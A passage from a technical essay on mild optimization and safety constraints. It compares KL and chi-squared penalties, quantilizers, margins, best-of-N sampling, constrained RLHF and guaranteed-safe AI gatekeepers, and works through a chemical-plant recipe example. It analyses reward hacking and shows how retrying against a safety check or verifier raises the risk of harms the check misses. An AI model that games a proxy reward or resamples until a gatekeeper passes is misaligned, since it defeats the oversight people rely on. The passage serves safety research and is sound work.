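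Husain and colleagues also show that the regularized policy is optimal for the adversary's reward even without regularization. This result is weaker than it sounds, because in a single decision the adversary makes all the actions equally good, so every policy is optimal for that reward.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out exactly which errors the penalty covers. Write Δ(*a*) for the amount by which the score overrates action *a*, with negative values for actions it underrates. The policy's true value is at least its score minus the KL penalty whenever

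$$\sum_a D(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le 1.$$

The condition requires underrated actions to balance the overrated ones. If no action is underrated and at least one is overrated, the sum exceeds 1 and the guarantee needs the extra logarithmic term from the table.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 actions, and that the disastrous one scores 5*β* and the others score zero. The worst case that the penalty covers lowers the disastrous action's value to 0.14*β* and raises each of the others to 0.14*β*. The penalty therefore protects the policy against a very large overestimate, but only if all the other actions are worth slightly more than their scores. If the other 999 scores are exact, the guarantee falls to zero, the value of an ordinary action.

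The condition also implies that no action may be overrated by more than *β* ln(1/*D*(*a*)). This limit is 6.9*β* for an action with a base probability of one in 1,000 and 13.8*β* for one with a base probability of one in a million. Under the quantilizer's assumption, the largest permitted error is proportional to 1/*D*(*a*), so it is a thousand times larger for the second action than for the first, which is why making a disastrous action rarer helps a quantilizer so much more.

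Brekelmans and colleagues cover a whole family of penalties, one of which is half the chi-squared divergence. With a penalty of (*λ*/2)χ², the best policy has the density ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)}=1+\frac{S(a)-\mathbb{E}_D[S]}{\lambda},$$

as long as this is not negative for any action. The ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. Close to the base distribution, KL divergence is about half of χ², so the two penalties nearly agree when *λ* = *β*. They separate when the score is badly wrong. If the disastrous action leads by 5*β*, the KL-regularized policy takes it 13% of the time and the chi-squared policy 0.6%. At a lead of 10*β*, the figures are 96% and 1.1%. The chi-squared policy is still not safe against arbitrary errors, since it takes the disastrous action with certainty once the lead reaches 1,000*λ*.

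How a researcher writes the penalty affects the apparent guarantee. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, used entropy without an explicit base distribution, and their analysis implied that the policy was not robust even for the reward it was trained on and that stronger regularization could make it less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues show that neither conclusion holds when the formula includes the uniform base distribution, even though the best policy stays the same.

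Such equivalences are weak evidence for a penalty by themselves, because almost any sensible penalty is the best response to some set of errors. A designer needs to know whether that set resembles the score's actual errors. The KL set suits thin-tailed errors but gives little protection when one rare action looks enormously better than it is.

### Errors in the dynamics

The results so far concern the score. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, claim that errors in the predicted dynamics call for a further regularizer. They study Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states with certain probabilities and collects rewards. For bounded errors in the rewards and in these transition probabilities, planning for the worst case amounts to subtracting the following penalty in each state:

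$$\|\pi\|\,\bigl(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\,\|v\|\bigr).$$

Here ‖*π*‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities, and *α*ᵣ and *α*ₚ are the sizes of the assumed reward and transition errors. The vector *v* contains the values of the states, and *γ* < 1 discounts future rewards. With a uniform base distribution, the term for reward errors is exactly the mean-square bound in the table. The term for transition errors is new and depends on how large the state values are.

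For example, suppose the model underestimates the probability of a breakdown by one percentage point. The plan's expected cost is then wrong by 0.1 if a breakdown costs 10, and by 10 if it costs 1,000. A penalty that depends only on the action probabilities is the same in both cases.

The penalty takes much less time to compute than the worst case it replaces. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds by solving the worst-case problems directly. However, their method requires small transition errors, particularly when the agent plans far ahead. With 25 states and *γ* = 0.99, their condition limits *α*ₚ to about 0.002. The formula can also overstate the danger, because it allows errors that make the probabilities add up to more or less than one. Raising the value of every state by the same amount therefore increases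 the penalty, although an error that kept the total at one would do no more harm than before.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that entropy regularization alone gives some protection against changed dynamics, which seems to conflict with the conclusion above. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal and then faced a barrier that was absent during training. The policy from standard reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the barrier, while the entropy-regularized policy used many routes and often got past it.

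The two results are compatible. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem gives a lower bound on performance, not an exact equivalence, and it requires the agent to train on a pessimistic version of the reward. This version includes the logarithm of the original reward and a term for how unpredictable the next state is, so computing it may require knowledge of the dynamics. The additional correction is still present, but in the reward rather than the penalty. Eysenbach and Levine also find that the policy becomes robust only with a fairly strong entropy term.

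Derman and colleagues' claim therefore holds when the designer knows the size of the model's error and nothing else. It is not true of every method that stays near a base distribution. Suppose the designer knows how often ordinary behaviour causes harm in the real world. For a sequence *τ* of states and actions, the real transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the density ratio and cancel:

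$$\frac{\pi(\tau)}{D(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\,|\,s_t)}{D(a_t\,|\,s_t)}.$$

A cap on this ratio limits real harm even if the agent's world model is badly wrong. If people crash on one journey in 10,000, a policy that makes no complete journey more than ten times as likely as it is for people will crash on at most one in 1,000, whatever its traffic model predicts. The cap must apply to whole journeys, because separate caps on each action multiply over the course of a journey.

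When a language model writes a single response, each step adds a token to the text, so the dynamics are known and only the reward can be wrong. Once the model uses tools or talks to people, it also has to predict how they will respond, and those predictions can be wrong too.

Research on robust reinforcement learning still treats transition error as a separate problem. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) optimizes against the worst plausible transitions when an agent learns from fixed data, because a learned model can extrapolate badly where the data are sparse. According to *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), early error sets based on norms or intervals described the mismatch between model and reality poorly, and sets based on a statistical distance, such as Wasserstein distance, are a better match for statistical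 uncertainty. By that standard, the sets for which Derman and colleagues get their simple formula are not the most realistic. But exact solutions for the better sets require a lot of computation, and many methods use approximations instead.

### Constant and variable margins

Margins and divergences are also alternative corrections for the optimizer's curse. When an optimizer estimates each plan's cost from data, the simplest correction adds the same margin to every estimate. The alternative uses each plan's worst expected cost over all outcome distributions within a small divergence of the data. Here the divergence measures uncertainty about the world and does not depend on how people behave.

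Liu and colleagues argue that the constant margin can be larger than necessary because the bounds that determine its size are often loose. Those bounds also depend on how complex the set of possible plans is, which may be hard to estimate. A KL-based set avoids both problems when there are finitely many possible outcomes. It is the least conservative of the corrections that hold for all plans at once at a given rate as the sample grows. They also give a counterexample with continuous outcomes in which the KL-based correction fails, so they combine KL with another distance.

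Unlike a constant margin, the KL-based correction can change the ranking of plans. For a small radius *η*, it adds roughly √(2*η*) standard deviations of the plan's own cost. With *η* = 0.02, a plan whose cost has a standard deviation of 10 gets a margin of 2, and one with a standard deviation of 1 gets 0.2. If their estimated costs are 50 and 51, the corrected costs are 52 and 51.2, so the optimizer picks the second plan. With a constant margin, it would pick the first, which is less predictable.

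### Staying within the data or close to it

Most experiments that compare a hard restriction with a divergence penalty come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The agent estimates the value of each action, and a hard maximizer tends to pick actions that the records don't contain, for which the estimates are least reliable.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) proposed BEAR in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. BEAR keeps the agent within the support of the data, so the agent may take any action that is reasonably likely under the recorded behaviour, in any proportion. They argued that matching the recorded distribution is too restrictive when the records are poor. If operators chose at random among 1,000 actions, always taking the best one would mean a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from their behaviour,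 although every action is well documented. On simulated robots, BEAR learned successfully from random, mediocre and good behaviour.

With a support constraint, as with constraint tightening, the agent optimizes fully within a restricted set, but the set comes from recorded behaviour rather than a world model's predictions. If the constraint excludes every action with a base probability below 1%, the density ratio cannot exceed 100, so the agent also has a quantilizer's guarantee with *q* = 1%.

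Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found less reason to prefer one kind of restriction. They compared several methods in a common framework, BRAC, by varying one component at a time. The choice of divergence made little difference, and simple penalties performed as well as more complicated methods. The divergences they compared included the distance measure that BEAR uses to approximate a support constraint.

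*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that distribution matching fails when recorded behaviour is much more variable in some states than in others, which could reconcile the two results. For example, a robot's operators might have driven aimlessly around an open hall but crossed a narrow bridge with great care. In the hall, choosing the best of 1,000 equally common directions requires a divergence of 6.9 nats from the recorded behaviour. On the bridge, raising the chance of a wrong turn from the operators' 1% to 50% requires only 1.6 nats. A single penalty weak enough to let the robot drive well in the hall would therefore let it fall off the bridge.

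Their solution reweights the data to approximate a support constraint, so the agent can stay close to the records in some states and depart from them in others. With uneven data of this kind, it outperformed earlier methods on Atari games, navigation and robot manipulation. When variability is similar across states, one well-chosen penalty may work just as well, which would fit the BRAC results. These experiments are several years old and used small networks and simulated tasks.

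### Thresholds on the reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) compared hard limits with a KL penalty in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained a small language model to hold a conversation, using a reward that combined several measures of quality. Raising each measure helped only up to a threshold, after which it made the conversation worse by a separate evaluation. They located these thresholds and used constrained reinforcement learning to keep each measure from exceeding its threshold. The constrained models did better on the evaluation than a model trained with the usual KL penalty on a fixed combination of rewards.

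The thresholds worked because the researchers could use the separate evaluation to find them. The right threshold for one component also depended on its correlation with the others, so tuning each separately could give the wrong thresholds. A KL penalty can be defined without such an evaluation, although a developer needs one to choose *β* well. The experiment therefore supports placing a limit where the score is known to become unreliable, but is weaker evidence about limits chosen without that knowledge. It also limited the reward itself, whereas a controller's margin limits predicted outcomes.

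### Best-of-*N* and correlated scores

Best-of-*N* sampling draws *N* responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. As in the earlier example with ten random draws, the density ratio cannot exceed *N*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this method assuming that the designer knows the score's mean-square error.

When scores are evenly spread, the mean-square bound on the error of best-of-*N* grows roughly with the square root of *N*/2. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the guaranteed value is 0.40 at *N* = 1, rises to 0.68 at *N* = 8, falls to 0.28 at *N* = 100 and is negative at *N* = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-*N* suffers from reward hacking when *N* is too large. With the right *N*, it can match any method, but only if good responses are not too rare under the original model.

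They propose a sampler based on a chi-squared penalty that does not perform worse as it draws more samples. In their experiments with language models, it reduced the over-optimization that best-of-*N* showed at large *N*. In the example with evenly spread scores, the best chi-squared policy guarantees 0.69. A well-tuned best-of-*N* does nearly as well, so the main advantage of the chi-squared approach in this example is that extra samples do no harm.

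Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation between the score and the true value. They define reward hacking as optimizing a score that correlates with true value under the base distribution and ending up with less true value than the base distribution had. Measure both quantities in standard deviations from their averages under the base distribution, and let *r* be their correlation. The score then equals *r* times the true value plus an unrelated part with standard deviation √(1 − *r*²). A policy can raise the average of that unrelated part by at most √((1 − *r*²)·χ²), so

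$$\text{gain in true value}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{gain in score}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Suppose the correlation *r* is 0.8. A policy with χ² = 1 that gains one standard deviation in score gains at least half a standard deviation in true value. A 10% quantilizer has χ² = 9 and, if scores are normally distributed, gains 1.75 standard deviations in score. The lower bound on its gain in true value is then slightly below zero, so even a high correlation does not guarantee an improvement. If the score and the true value were jointly normal, the quantilizer would gain 1.4 standard deviations in true value, well above this worst-case bound.

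For a single decision, a chi-squared penalty performs better than this bound implies. As long as every action keeps some probability, the density ratio is a straight-line function of the score, and the gain in true value is exactly *r* times the gain in score. A positive correlation is then enough to rule out reward hacking. The guarantee weakens when the penalty is so small that the policy gives some actions zero probability.

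When decisions come in sequence, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there, not just the action probabilities within each state. A small change in steering can take a car to places the base policy never visits, yet may make little difference when only individual actions are compared. Their four test settings included traffic control, pandemic policy and RLHF. They report that a chi-squared penalty on these visit frequencies prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions.

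This conflicts with BRAC's finding that the choice of divergence hardly matters, but the tasks differ. In offline reinforcement learning, the largest errors lie outside the data, and any reasonable penalty discourages the agent from going there. In the newer experiments, the score can also be wrong about behaviour that the base policy sometimes produces, and the penalties treat large density ratios very differently. The strength of optimization probably also matters, since KL and chi-squared penalties are almost interchangeable for a policy that stays near its base distribution.

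## Can the two be combined, and does the order matter?

Margins suit errors whose size a designer can bound, and quantilizers suit errors that are rare in ordinary behaviour. Many systems face both kinds, so it makes sense to try combining the two safeguards. How well this works depends on whether the constraint is applied before or after the random choice, and on what the system does when its choice violates the constraint.

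### A thousand recipes

Suppose a chemical plant has 1,000 possible recipes, and its operators are equally likely to choose any of them. A thermal model predicts that 300 would exceed a tightened temperature limit. Of these, 90 are among the 100 recipes with the best predicted yields, because hotter reactions tend to produce more. Only 30 recipes would actually exceed the original limit, and all of them are among those 90. Another recipe passes the temperature check but contaminates the product through a reaction that the model leaves out. That omission also gives it the best predicted yield of all.

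The top 100 recipes therefore include 90 that the check forbids and 10 that it permits, one of which is faulty. The table compares several ways of choosing. Its last column assumes that predicted yields are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that doing nothing yields 0.

| How the plant chooses | Chance of harm | Highest density ratio | Average predicted yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, like the operators | 3.1% | 1 | 0.50 |
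| Hard maximizer inside the tightened set | 100% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10% quantilizer without the constraint | 31% | 10 | 0.95 |
| Tighten, then quantilize the remaining 700 | 1.4% | 14.3 | 0.87 |
| Quantilize, then resample until the check permits a recipe | 10% | 100 | 0.95 |
| Quantilize, then do nothing if the check refuses | 1% | 10 | 0.10 |

The hard maximizer never overheats the reactor, because the margin excludes all 30 dangerous recipes. But nothing limits the probability it gives the faulty recipe, which rises from 0.1% to 100%. The quantilizer without the constraint makes each of the 31 harmful recipes ten times as likely, so its risk is ten times the operators' risk.

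If the plant tightens the limit first, the quantilizer draws from the best 70 of the 700 permitted recipes, and only one of the 70 is harmful. The margin deals with overheating, and the quantilizer limits the damage from the fault that nobody modelled. If the plant quantilizes first and resamples, it chooses among the ten permitted recipes in the top 100, so the harmful one comes up seven times as often.

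### Conditioning on a constraint is selection

Rejecting an option makes every remaining option more likely. In the recipe example, the check alone raises the probability of each permitted recipe from 1/1,000 to 1/700. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilization to picking an apple at random from a heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe. If an inspector throws away good apples and misses the rotten one, the rotten one is more likely to be picked.

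Write *D*(*F*) for the base probability of the permitted set *F*, and *Q*<sub>q</sub>(*F*) for the probability that the quantilizer draws a permitted recipe. The highest possible density ratios are then

$$\text{filter first: } \frac{1}{q\,D(F)}, \qquad \text{quantilize, then resample: } \frac{1}{q\,Q_q(F)}.$$

Here *D*(*F*) is 70%, but *Q*<sub>q</sub>(*F*) is 10%, because the forbidden recipes cluster among those with high yields. If the check rejected 30% of recipes at every level of yield, both probabilities would be 70% and the order would not matter. Control problems are usually more like the recipe example, since the most profitable plans tend to lie near a limit.

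Resampling also makes the plant more sensitive to mistakes in the check. If the check misses three of the 30 overheating recipes, the top 100 include 13 permitted recipes, four of them harmful, and resampling causes harm 31% of the time. The check still catches nine out of ten overheating recipes, but it rejects a similar share of the harmless ones, so the risk is as high as with no constraint. Filtering first keeps the risk at 5.7%.

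Doing nothing after a refusal keeps the risk at 1% only if the plant doesn't try again. If it tries every hour until the check permits a recipe, it makes ten attempts on average, and the chance of harm from each batch it produces returns to 10%. The plant could instead run a standard recipe after a refusal, but it would then use that recipe 90% of the time, so the engineers would have to test it individually and could not rely on the quantilizer's bound for it.

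A larger margin can increase the risk from an error it doesn't cover. If the engineers tightened the limit until only 100 recipes passed, including the faulty one, a 10% quantilizer over those 100 would choose among ten and cause harm 10% of the time. The engineers can prevent this by measuring *q* against the original 1,000 recipes, adding the best permitted recipes until the set holds 10% of the original base probability. With 700 permitted recipes, the plant draws from the best 100. The risk of harm is 1%, the plant always produces something, and the average predicted yield is 0.85. By the same argument as for the ordinary quantilizer, no other policy that obeys both the constraint and the cap has a higher average score. If only 50 recipes pass, the plant must do nothing half the time to stay within the cap.

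For a KL-regularized policy with a fixed *β*, the order doesn't matter, because the policy multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends on the score, and the constraint sets some probabilities to zero. With *β* = 0.1 and the same recipes, the constraint lowers the chance of harm from about 20% to about 3% in either order. With a fixed KL budget, the starting distribution does matter, because measuring divergence from the filtered distribution instead of the original leaves out the filter's own contribution, ln(1/*D*(*F*)). This is 0.36 nats if the check permits 70% of actions, and 6.9 nats if it permits one in 1,000.

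Filtering first doesn't have to take many more checks. The plant can draw recipes at random until ten have passed, which takes about 14 checks, then use whichever of those ten has the best predicted yield. The faulty recipe has a 1/70 chance of being among the ten, the same risk as when the plant ranks all 700.

### Language models with a cost limit

Some training methods for language models combine a KL term with a separate limit on harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) states the general problem as maximizing KL-regularized reward while keeping the expected value of a learned harmfulness score for the responses below a limit.

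Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin to this limit. Their method, HC-RLHF, requires

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau,$$

where *τ* is the limit and *K* depends on the amount of data and the required confidence. After training, the method tests the model on prompts that it set aside. If an upper confidence bound on the average cost meets the limit, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found".

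The margin in training is deliberately larger than the test requires. The extra margin allows for the optimizer's curse, which arises because training selects among many versions of the model using the same data. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the test requires an average cost 0.02 standard deviations below the limit, while the training formula requires about 0.7 with a batch of 64 responses. The final test uses fresh data, so this selection does not bias it, but repeating the whole procedure until a model passes would bias it.

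The KL term and the margin address different errors. The KL term helps if the reward or cost model is unreliable on unusual responses, and the margin covers sampling error in the average cost. The margin doesn't cover errors in the cost model, because the same model is used in both training and testing. The guarantee also applies only to the average cost, so very low costs on most responses can offset a few severe harms.

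The zero point of the cost scale is another weakness. The cost model learns from judgments about which of two responses is more harmful, and these judgments determine only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well but could push a model that had counted as safe over the limit. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the method that HC-RLHF extends, adds terms to the cost model's training that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

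In the HC-RLHF experiments, the method was allowed to return an unsafe model up to 10% of the time, and it returned none in 30 runs with 1,000 training prompts. A method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of doing as well. Safety was again measured with the cost model. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's responses more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%, and more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. Both methods use a KL term, so this comparison is some evidence that the changes to the cost limit help, but it doesn't show what the KL term adds.

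The two parts can also work against each other. Training turns the cost limit into a penalty with a weight *λ*, which rises while the model breaks the limit. Leaving aside the margin, the best policy for a reward *r* and a cost *c* is proportional to

$$D(a)\,e^{(r(a)-\lambda c(a))/\beta}.$$

If the cost model understates a response's cost by one unit, the policy makes that response *e*^(*λ*/*β*) times as likely as it should be. For *β* = 1 and *λ* = 5, the factor is 148. A strict cost limit can therefore weaken the KL term's protection against errors in the cost. *Safe RLHF* splits the KL term equally between reward and cost, then divides the combined objective by 1 + *λ*, so the KL penalty keeps its strength as *λ* rises. With *β* = 1, the same error cannot raise the response's relative probability by more than a factor of 7.4.

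### Letting a safe policy set the limit

A constraint can also determine how mild the optimizer has to be. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, whose risk is acceptable, and records of how often its actions broke a limit. A developer trains a new policy by any method and states how much risk is tolerable. The procedure then uses the records to calculate how far the new policy may depart from the safe one.

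If *π*₀ is the safe policy and *π* the new one, the combined policy is

$$\pi_b(a) = \frac{\min\bigl(\pi(a),\; b\,\pi_0(a)\bigr)}{\psi}.$$

The threshold *b* limits the density ratio, and *ψ* makes the probabilities add up to one. A low *b* gives the safe policy, and a high *b* gives the new policy.

Dividing by *ψ* raises the cap on the density ratio from *b* to *b*/*ψ*, which can be much higher. Suppose the safe policy chooses among 1,000 recipes with equal probability, and a new policy chooses one of them 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the others. With *b* = 10, clipping lowers the favourite's probability to 1%, but the probabilities then add up to only 2%. Dividing by this total raises the favourite's probability to 50% and its density ratio to 500. The division has the same effect as resampling, because the system can produce the combined policy by drawing from the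 new policy and rejecting some of the draws. *ψ* is the fraction it accepts.

Prinster and colleagues account for this by estimating the risk of the policy after division. They weight each recorded violation by how much more likely the combined policy is to take that action. They start from a low threshold and raise it until the estimate first exceeds the tolerated risk, because choosing the most aggressive policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk was underestimated. They also add an imaginary observation with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight.

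This imaginary observation limits how far the policy can move from the safe policy with a given amount of data. Suppose the safe policy has 1,000 recorded actions with no violations. If the largest density ratio is 10, the estimated risk is still 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the largest ratio is 100, the estimated risk is 9%. With a tolerance of 5%, the ratio cannot exceed about 53.

The resulting guarantee lets the expected loss exceed the stated risk by a small amount, which depends on how much the threshold would change if one observation were different. For losses between 0 and 1, with a stated risk of 5% and a typical change of 1%, the expected loss is at most about 6%. Finding the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

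In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of biomolecular design. Without risk control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rules. With a tolerated risk above 60%, the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. A tolerance this high makes sense when a violation only wastes a trial, so the experiment provides little evidence about preventing rare disasters.

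This design doesn't need a world model, because the records contain the real consequences of the safe policy's actions. It could therefore limit the unmodelled contamination in the recipe example, if the plant measures contamination and counts it as a violation. The guarantee is an average over situations, so it can hold even if the policy is unsafe in a particular situation. It can fail if the situations change.

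### Path-integral control

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) resembles a KL-regularized policy but loses one of that policy's main protections at the last step. The controller generates many candidate plans by adding random noise to its previous plan, and predicts the cost of each. It then gives exponentially more weight to lower-cost plans. According to *BC-MPPI* (2025), modern versions evaluate thousands of trajectories in less than a millisecond on a graphics processor.

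The controller usually executes the weighted average of the candidates. *XR-DT* (2025), which uses MPPI to move robots safely around people, also smooths this average before applying its first input. If the controller instead executed one candidate, chosen at random according to the weights, it would approximately follow a KL-regularized policy, with the noisy candidates as the base distribution. The average can be unsafe even if every candidate was safe. For example, if half of the weight is on plans that pass an obstacle on the left and half on plans that pass it on the right, the average goes straight into the obstacle.

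Averaging also breaks the cap on the density ratio. If 1,000 candidates have equal weights, their average has about 1/32 the standard deviation of a single candidate. For a single input, the executed value's probability density near the previous plan is therefore about 32 times a single candidate's, even though no candidate scored better than another. The base distribution is also just noise around the controller's own last plan, so nobody has reason to trust it as they might trust human behaviour.

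Standard MPPI penalizes constraint violations in the cost instead of forbidding them, as *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) explains, and it can make unsafe decisions when no candidate is feasible. *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) points out that rejecting infeasible candidates outright leaves fewer effective samples, so a few plans can dominate the average. Its method adjusts its caution according to how far recent predictions differed from what happened.

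Tube-MPPI handles disturbances as tube MPC does, by using feedback to steer the system towards a nominal plan. *Constrained Covariance Steering Based Tube-MPPI* (2021) explains that the controller runs MPPI for both the real and the nominal system. *Chance-Constrained Information-Theoretic Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Safety Shielding* (Yin, Tsiotras and Berntorp, 2024) instead uses random simulations to estimate how uncertain future states are, and applies chance constraints to the result. Its controller broke constraints much less often than some earlier MPPI methods in a realistic race-car simulation.

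In these designs, the tube or chance constraint handles disturbances, and the soft weighting mainly lets the planner search without calculating gradients. If the tightened limits are linear, the average of permitted plans is also permitted. This isn't guaranteed around obstacles, because averaging a plan that passes on the left with one that passes on the right can produce a plan that hits the obstacle.

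### Guaranteed-safe AI

Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI rely mainly on constraints, but they also allow mild optimization. The main text of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't mention quantilizers, but it allows any method of building the AI system as long as a verifier can show that the system, or its output, meets a safety specification. A developer could therefore use a quantilizer and have the verifier check it or its output.

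The paper does address the pressure a strong optimizer puts on a specification. It requires specifications that a system can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". As with any hard limit, the system then gains nothing by exceeding the specification, but it may still maximize its performance on the task. The paper warns that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimization. It also suggests conservative specifications, which, much like a margin, exclude some safe behaviour to make sure they exclude unsafe behaviour.

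The order of checking and choosing matters here too. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a "gatekeeper" that allows an AI system to act only within verified limits. The plan includes a proof checker that AI systems can use to test their outputs, trying again until one passes, which is the resampling procedure from the recipe example. If one output in 1,000 passes, every passing output becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was in a single attempt. This does no damage for harms that the specification and world model cover correctly, but it can multiply the risk of other harms.

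*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommends a backup system that takes over if the main AI system is disabled, since just switching off a self-driving car would be dangerous. If a gatekeeper hands control to a tested backup after a refusal, instead of letting the main system try again, it avoids the selection that comes from retries.

The programme has since changed direction. The May 2026 version of Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* reports moving £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. One kind of specification in the new plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Like a base distribution, this limit gives the system a reference point, but it compares outcomes instead of actions, so it needs a world model. The plan also includes monitoring for observations that disagree with that model.

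It is an open question whether strong guarantees would themselves lead to milder behaviour. Dalrymple (davidad) outlined an earlier plan, which he now considers largely outdated, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. One reader argued that if the plan worked, there should be a small example in which only a new, milder kind of optimization satisfied the safety theorem. Such an example would show that the constraint did more than shrink the feasible set.

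Dima and colleagues come closer to combining the approaches with their non-maximizing agents. They compare the agents' aspiration sets to safety specifications and describe their guarantee as verifiable in a similar sense. The guarantee assumes an accurate model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. Scaling such guarantees to current AI is much harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded in 2025 that quantitative and formal methods could not yet provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

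### Lost performance and false confidence

In the recipe example, quantilizing lowers the average predicted yield from 1.00 to 0.95, and filtering before quantilizing lowers it further, to 0.87. This second drop occurs because the quantilizer draws from the whole top fraction, and the margin removes most of the best recipes. The margin doesn't lower the hard maximizer's predicted yield, because the top-ranked recipe passes the check.

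But using both safeguards can improve performance when the acceptable risk is fixed. Suppose the plant may cause harm at most 10% of the time. Without the constraint, ordinary behaviour is harmful 3.1% of the time, so the 1/*q* bound requires a *q* of at least 31%, which gives an average predicted yield of about 0.85. With the constraint, the harmful recipes still permitted make up only 0.1% of the original recipes. The plant can then choose among the best ten permitted recipes, with an average predicted yield of 0.95. The engineers would need good evidence for the 0.1% figure.

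*Safe RLHF* also has to train a reward model and a cost model in addition to the language model, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* criticizes the memory and computation this requires.

False confidence is harder to measure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that the failure rates of two redundant components multiply only if the failures are independent. Suppose 1% of ordinary recipes are harmful and the check misses 1% of those, so 0.01% of recipes are both harmful and permitted. If the misses are unrelated to predicted yield, a 10% quantilizer that filters first picks such a recipe about 0.01% of the time. If the error that hides the harm also raises the predicted yield, the rate is about 0.1%.

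The quantilizer still limits the damage in this case because its bound doesn't require independence, but the bound does depend on a reliable estimate of how often ordinary behaviour causes harm. If the engineers take that estimate from the same world model as the constraint, a hazard missing from the model counts as zero in both calculations. The quantilizer could then make that hazard much more common, and neither safeguard would give any warning.

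Dalrymple's gatekeeper could face this problem, since frontier AI models would help build the world model, search for proofs and provide the system that acts. Under the plan, human experts would audit the world model and a formally verified program would check the proofs. The program would catch an invalid proof, but only the audit or later monitoring could find a hazard missing from the world model.
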